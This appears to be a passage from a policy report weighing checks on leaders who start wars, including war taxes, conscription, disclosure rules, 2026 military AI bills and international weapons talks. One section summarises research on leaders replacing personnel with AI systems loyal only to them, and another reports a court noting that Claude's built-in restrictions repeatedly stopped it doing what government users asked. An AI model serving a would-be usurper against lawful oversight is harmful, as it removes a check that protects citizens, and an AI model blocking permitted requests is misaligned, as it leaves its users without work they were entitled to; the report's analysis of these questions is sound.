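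Flores-Macías and Kreps (2017), in *Borrowing Support for War*, ran experiments in the United States and Britain to compare support for wars funded by taxes and by debt. Taxes reduced support by around 15%, according to Peace Science Digest's *War Finance Methods and Public Support for War*, because people felt the cost directly. That is enough to turn a narrow majority for war into a minority. Some earlier researchers had thought that the choice hardly mattered, or that patriotic voters would pay a war tax willingly.

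The drop was similar in both countries, for different types of conflict and among supporters of different parties. The similarity across parties matters most, because few things seem to change the minds of a president's own voters. A draft hardly changed Republicans' support for sending troops to Korea in Kriner and Shen's experiment, but a tax seems to reduce support across parties. The experiments used imaginary wars, however, and in a real one a popular president might persuade supporters that the tax was worth paying.

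Leaders behave as if they fear war taxes. A scholar of war finance interviewed by Phenomenal World (2019) argues that leaders who expect a war to be unpopular pay for it in ways that keep citizens from noticing the cost. George W. Bush signed a large tax cut two months after invading Iraq. In 2009 David Obey, who chaired the House committee in charge of spending, proposed a surtax to pay for the war in Afghanistan, but Congress didn't pass it. Economists often recommend borrowing for large temporary expenses, however, so the absence of war taxes doesn't prove that presidents are hiding the cost.

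Leaders can avoid a war tax most easily by borrowing, so the tax would have to start automatically, without a vote during the war. Even then, it would do little to restrain small operations. By early June, the Iran war had officially cost about $220 per household, which people would notice on a tax bill. A $500 million drone campaign would cost less than $4 per household. A government can also fight a short war with weapons it already owns and ask for the money to replace them later, after the leader has had any boost from the war.

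Americans did pay something like a tax for the Iran war through higher fuel prices. That cost was large, but nobody could be sure of it in advance, and Trump attacked anyway. A tax already written into law would have the advantage of being certain.

### Conscription

Sarah Kreps, one of the two researchers behind the tax experiments, has argued that American leaders escaped public pressure over wars by borrowing to pay for them and fighting them with volunteers. Americans in Horowitz and Levendusky's experiment were less willing to support a war that involved a draft, so bringing back the draft might seem the natural remedy.

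A low-casualty war gives people little reason to fear a draft. Suppose a country has 2 million people of the right age. If a war needs 100,000 draftees, each person has a one-in-20 chance of being drafted. If it needs 2,000 drone operators, the chance is one in 1,000, and the operators may never leave their own country.

The government could draft more people than it needs, but the draftees would restrain the leader only if they were in real danger. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' recommendation to keep many people on the battlefield has the same problem. An army that followed it would let some of its soldiers die in the wars that do happen, in the hope of preventing others. Few armies would keep to this rule once their soldiers started dying, and it is hard to see why the soldiers should accept it.

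Governments that have a draft can also avoid its political effects by sending only volunteers. François Mitterrand kept conscripts out of the French force in the 1991 Gulf War, and Russia has officially kept them out of Ukraine while paying large bonuses to men who sign up. Both governments apparently feared how the public would react to the deaths of conscripts, which suggests that a draft does restrain leaders, but both still went to war.

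The risk of having to draft soldiers if an air campaign fails might still restrain a leader who isn't sure the war will stay small. But the leaders most likely to start such a war are usually confident that it won't fail. Vladimir Putin apparently expected a short war in 2022 and ended up calling up about 300,000 reservists.

### Making the government report what it does

A leader hoping for a rally benefits if the public sees a successful strike and little else. Rules requiring the government to report its strikes, the civilians it kills and its use of AI would give journalists and opposition politicians something to criticise. Richard Brody argues that such criticism prevents rallies.

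Reporting can change what a government does. In 2022 the Pentagon drew up a plan to reduce civilian harm after journalists exposed botched air strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, and by the end of 2024 it had hired more than 160 people to carry it out. They were supposed to map where civilians lived before a strike and to investigate reports of deaths afterwards. The second Trump administration then dismantled most of this, as Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* describes:

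| | Before | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon staff working on civilian harm | More than 160 | About a tenth of that |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | Nearly 40 | 7 |
| Central Command's team, which covers Iran | About 10 | 1 |
| Yearly funding | $72.8 million (estimated need) | $11.6 million in 2026, apparently none requested for 2027 |

Officials had asked the defence secretary to abolish the centre, but he could not because Congress had created it by law, so the administration cut its staff instead. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded that the department had not fully met any of the plan's objectives by the end of September 2025. The senior official responsible replied that the department was complying with the law because the centre still had full-time staff.

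During the Iran war, a senator asked Admiral Brad Cooper whether Central Command had looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on schools and hospitals, and Cooper said it had not. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend checking, and that only the strike on the school in Minab matched an American attack. A weekend seems too short to investigate that many strikes properly.

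A president can cancel a reporting rule even more easily if Congress has not written it into law. In 2016 Barack Obama ordered the government to publish yearly figures for strikes outside war zones, including the CIA's, and for the civilian deaths they caused. Trump revoked the requirement in 2019.

### The 2026 proposals on military AI

Members of Congress introduced several bills on military AI in the spring and summer of 2026, partly in response to the Iran war and a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the Senate bills. Most of them rely on human judgment as the main safeguard, but none says how much time or information a person needs in order to judge properly. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout* describes the bill by Adam Schiff,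 and the summary site PolicyRisk, in *S4707* (2026), covers the one by Chris Coons and Jack Reed. These are the parts that bear most on disclosure and outside control:

| Sponsor | What the bill would require |
|---|---|
| Schiff | Detailed records of how the military chose its targets, and protection for whistleblowers |
| Coons and Reed | Notice to Congress, and 30 days to object, before the use of weapons that no human continuously monitors |
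| Kirsten Gillibrand | Further human review when an AI system gives an uncertain or odd result |
| Elissa Slotkin | Proof that AI systems that use force make no more errors than trained people |

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee included much of the Coons and Reed bill in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central file of failures and near misses. Such records could have settled much sooner what part Maven played in the Minab strike. But the same draft would require the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the office that would test them faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

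The rules were not yet law by mid-October. The House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had only got through committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still urging Congress to include limits on military AI (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

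Even if the proposed restrictions become law, there would be ways around them. Critics who spoke to Responsible Statecraft pointed to exceptions for "extraordinary circumstances" and the undefined phrase "appropriate" human judgment. One of them, Klare, thought the exceptions strict but said a determined Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress". Private companies also own many of the systems, and the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* questions whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to check those systems.

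More basically, these bills concern how the military finds and attacks targets, so a president could start a war for personal reasons and comply with every one of them. Voters also learn little from records of how officers chose a target if those records stay classified. The bills could still make a war politically riskier, because a leader would know that evidence of mistakes exists and may come out.

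### Can foreign deaths take the place of a country's own?

If a war kills few of the attacker's soldiers but many foreigners, voters could in principle punish the leader for the foreign deaths. Walsh and Schulzke's experiments suggest that they might, since likely civilian deaths reduced support for an attack more than the use of ground troops did.

Real wars give much less reason to expect that foreign civilian deaths would restrain a leader. In 2021 the monitoring group Airwars estimated that American operations had killed more than 20,000 civilians over two decades of counterterrorism, and these deaths did presidents little visible damage. In surveys by Fetzer and colleagues, even allied soldiers' deaths moved opinion much less than a country's own losses did, and allies presumably get more sympathy than an enemy state's population.

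The experiments and the record may differ because participants in an experiment always learn about the deaths. In real wars, other news can crowd out even the deaths of a country's own soldiers, and foreign deaths are easier to miss. They often happen where reporters cannot go, and the government can dispute who the victims were. Obama's administration reportedly counted men of fighting age in a strike zone as militants unless evidence later showed otherwise.

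Minab was an exception. More than a hundred children died there, the coverage was extensive, and support for the Iran war fell over the following months. But fuel prices were rising and Americans were dying too, so nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the deaths at the school.

Foreign deaths could restrain a leader somewhat, but only with reliable reporting, and much less than the deaths of the country's own soldiers would. A dead soldier's family tells its neighbours and local newspaper, whether or not the government publishes anything. Foreign families seldom have that influence on voters in the attacking country.

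### Officers and soldiers who refuse

A leader needs officers to plan a war and thousands of others to carry it out, so a leader with a poor reason for fighting risks resignations, leaks or refusal. In Argentina, for example, two of the junta's three commanders voted down the navy's plan to invade the Falklands in 1978.

Refusal is rarer further down the ranks. Soldiers must disobey a clearly illegal order, but courts have not let them decide whether a war is legal or wise. Ehren Watada, an American officer, refused to go to Iraq in 2006 because he considered the war illegal. His trial collapsed, and he left the army in 2009 while the war continued. Admiral Alvin Holsey, who headed the command in charge of the boat strikes in the Caribbean, announced his early retirement in October 2025, reportedly after raising concerns about the strikes, but they continued.

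A professional army that stays out of politics is safer for democracy, but it may also obey a leader who is abusing power. The Belfer Center's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* reports that weaker, apolitical armies tend to go along when a president seizes extra powers, while strong, politicised armies more often stage their own coups. An illegal seizure of power at home is a much clearer wrong than a questionable war abroad, so there is little reason to expect an army that accepts such a seizure to refuse the war.

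Automation could remove even this weak check. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders could eventually replace human personnel with AI systems loyal only to them, and would then no longer need to win people over. The paper is about coups, but if its argument also applies to war, a leader who needs fewer people to wage a war would have to convince fewer people that it is worth fighting.

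That process has already begun in a modest way. In exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000. If each person who knew about a doubtful operation had a one-in-1,000 chance of telling a journalist, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86% with 2,000 people and about 2% with 20. Real leaks don't work this neatly, but a small team is easier to keep quiet.

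Davidson and colleagues' argument is mainly a warning about the future. The United States still used more than 150 aircraft to capture one man in Venezuela, and ships, bases and supply lines need many people. AI could also restrain a leader if its makers designed it to. *AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's summary of the research it published, recommends requiring AI systems to follow the law, both in the documents that describe how a model should behave and in contracts with governments.

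This is a sensible precaution against coups, but it would be harder to apply to wars. Lawyers still disagree about whether the boat strikes were "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution. If an AI system had to follow the law, somebody would have to decide which interpretation it should use, and the military would presumably tell it to use the president's.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI to the military can also refuse, and the first serious test of this came in 2026. Anthropic, the maker of the language model Claude, had a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. They disagreed about two limits in the terms, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human control. In February, Anthropic objected when the Pentagon rejected its proposed safeguards, according to Just Security. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that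 the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026). Anthropic was willing to help the military fight but would not give up its two limits on how Claude could be used. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, and signed a contract with OpenAI, a major competitor.

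Two courts reached different conclusions about the label:

- On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the Pentagon's measures were unlawful retaliation. The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains, but it could not punish Anthropic more widely for refusing its terms and criticising it in public.
- On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label in a parallel case, by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on supply chain security. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

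The Pentagon's case rests on reliability as well as freedom of action, since a commander has good reason to worry about a tool that may stop working mid-battle. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also argued over whether their contract barred Claude's use in a military operation already under way. The majority held that the president and the defence secretary have to balance such risks.

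Anthropic argued that the exclusion was arbitrary, went beyond the 2018 law and violated the Constitution. Treating a company that openly states its limits as a security threat also seems hard to justify when the military can buy from another supplier. But voters did not elect Anthropic, and the power to veto a bad war would also let a company veto a necessary one.

Whatever the courts decide, the dispute did not restrain the use of force. Neither of Anthropic's limits concerned the reason for a war, so its terms would have allowed a diversionary war in which humans approved the strikes. The Pentagon also replaced its supplier quickly. In a June court filing, its AI chief stated that a version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had contributed to work in Maven during the Iran war.

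Something similar happened in 2018, when thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven. Google did not renew the contract, and other companies took over the work. One supplier's refusal restrains a government only if the others refuse too, and competition gives them a reason not to. A government could also avoid the need for a willing supplier by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The label may also discourage other companies from setting limits.

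Coons and Reed's bill was partly a response to this dispute, according to *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026). If Congress wrote such limits into law, they would apply to every supplier, so no company would lose business by insisting on them.

### International rules

In November 2026, 128 countries met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text grew weaker over the week:

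1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding agreement by 2028.
2. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", although nobody seemed sure what that was.
3. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft proposed negotiating an "instrument" with prohibitions and restrictions, and left open whether it would be binding.
4. By half past three, Russia had objected to the word "negotiate", and the prohibitions were gone too.

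Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that countries at the UN arms conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons and will keep talking until 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this shortfall to American and Russian opposition. The agreement is a start, but because it requires consensus, either country can still block a binding treaty.

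Even the stronger drafts would have done little about diversionary war, because they dealt with international humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight. It requires them to distinguish soldiers from civilians, for example, and applies equally to the aggressor and the victim. The delegates in Geneva mostly debated how to clarify that law for autonomous weapons. The UN Charter governs whether a country may go to war at all, and it forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, whatever the weapon.

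A complete ban on autonomous weapons could make some wars more dangerous for the attacker's soldiers, but it would still allow remotely piloted drones and cruise missiles, which already keep those soldiers at a distance. As far as is publicly known, people approved the targets in the Iran war, so such a ban would have allowed most of that campaign.

Since 2018 the International Criminal Court has also been able to prosecute leaders personally for the crime of aggression. In principle, this is the remedy the bargaining model implies, because it sets a private penalty against the leader's private benefit. But the court generally cannot prosecute citizens of non-member countries for this crime, and the United States, Russia, China and Israel are not members.

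Bans on particular weapons have sometimes worked. Countries agreed in 1995 not to use lasers designed to blind people, and armies have largely complied. But blinding lasers were not very useful, and countries tend to abandon a ban when they feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all worried about Russia, decided to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Drones and AI matter far more to modern armies than either weapon, so a ban on them would probably be harder to keep.

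Clearer law could restrain a leader indirectly. Walsh and Schulzke's respondents reacted less reliably to a disputed legal objection than to a clear one. Rules that settled some of these disputes would therefore give a leader's opponents a stronger argument, though mainly about how the leader was fighting.

### Which checks have the best evidence

From the strongest evidence to the weakest, the order is roughly this:

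1. War taxes. Experiments in two countries show that they reduce support for war, and among supporters of both sides. Nobody has tested whether a tax fixed in advance would stop a leader from attacking.
2. Disclosure of civilian deaths. Experiments show that people care about these deaths when they know of them, and press reports have changed Pentagon policy. The evidence that they damage leaders in real wars is weak.
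3. Conscription. The experiments are about as good as those on taxes, but countries with a draft don't clearly start fewer wars, and a war that needs few soldiers avoids most of the effect.
4. Refusal by officers and soldiers. The evidence consists of individual cases, and the clearest success, in Argentina in 1978, involved commanders with a formal vote.
5. Refusal by AI companies. Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026 both held to their limits, and the military went on without them.
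6. International rules on autonomous weapons. They don't exist yet, and the ones under discussion would not govern the decision to start a war.

The ranking would be different for a small strike before an election. A tax to pay for it would be too small to notice and a draft would be irrelevant, so disclosure is probably the most useful of the six restraints, though it is also one of the easiest for a government to weaken.
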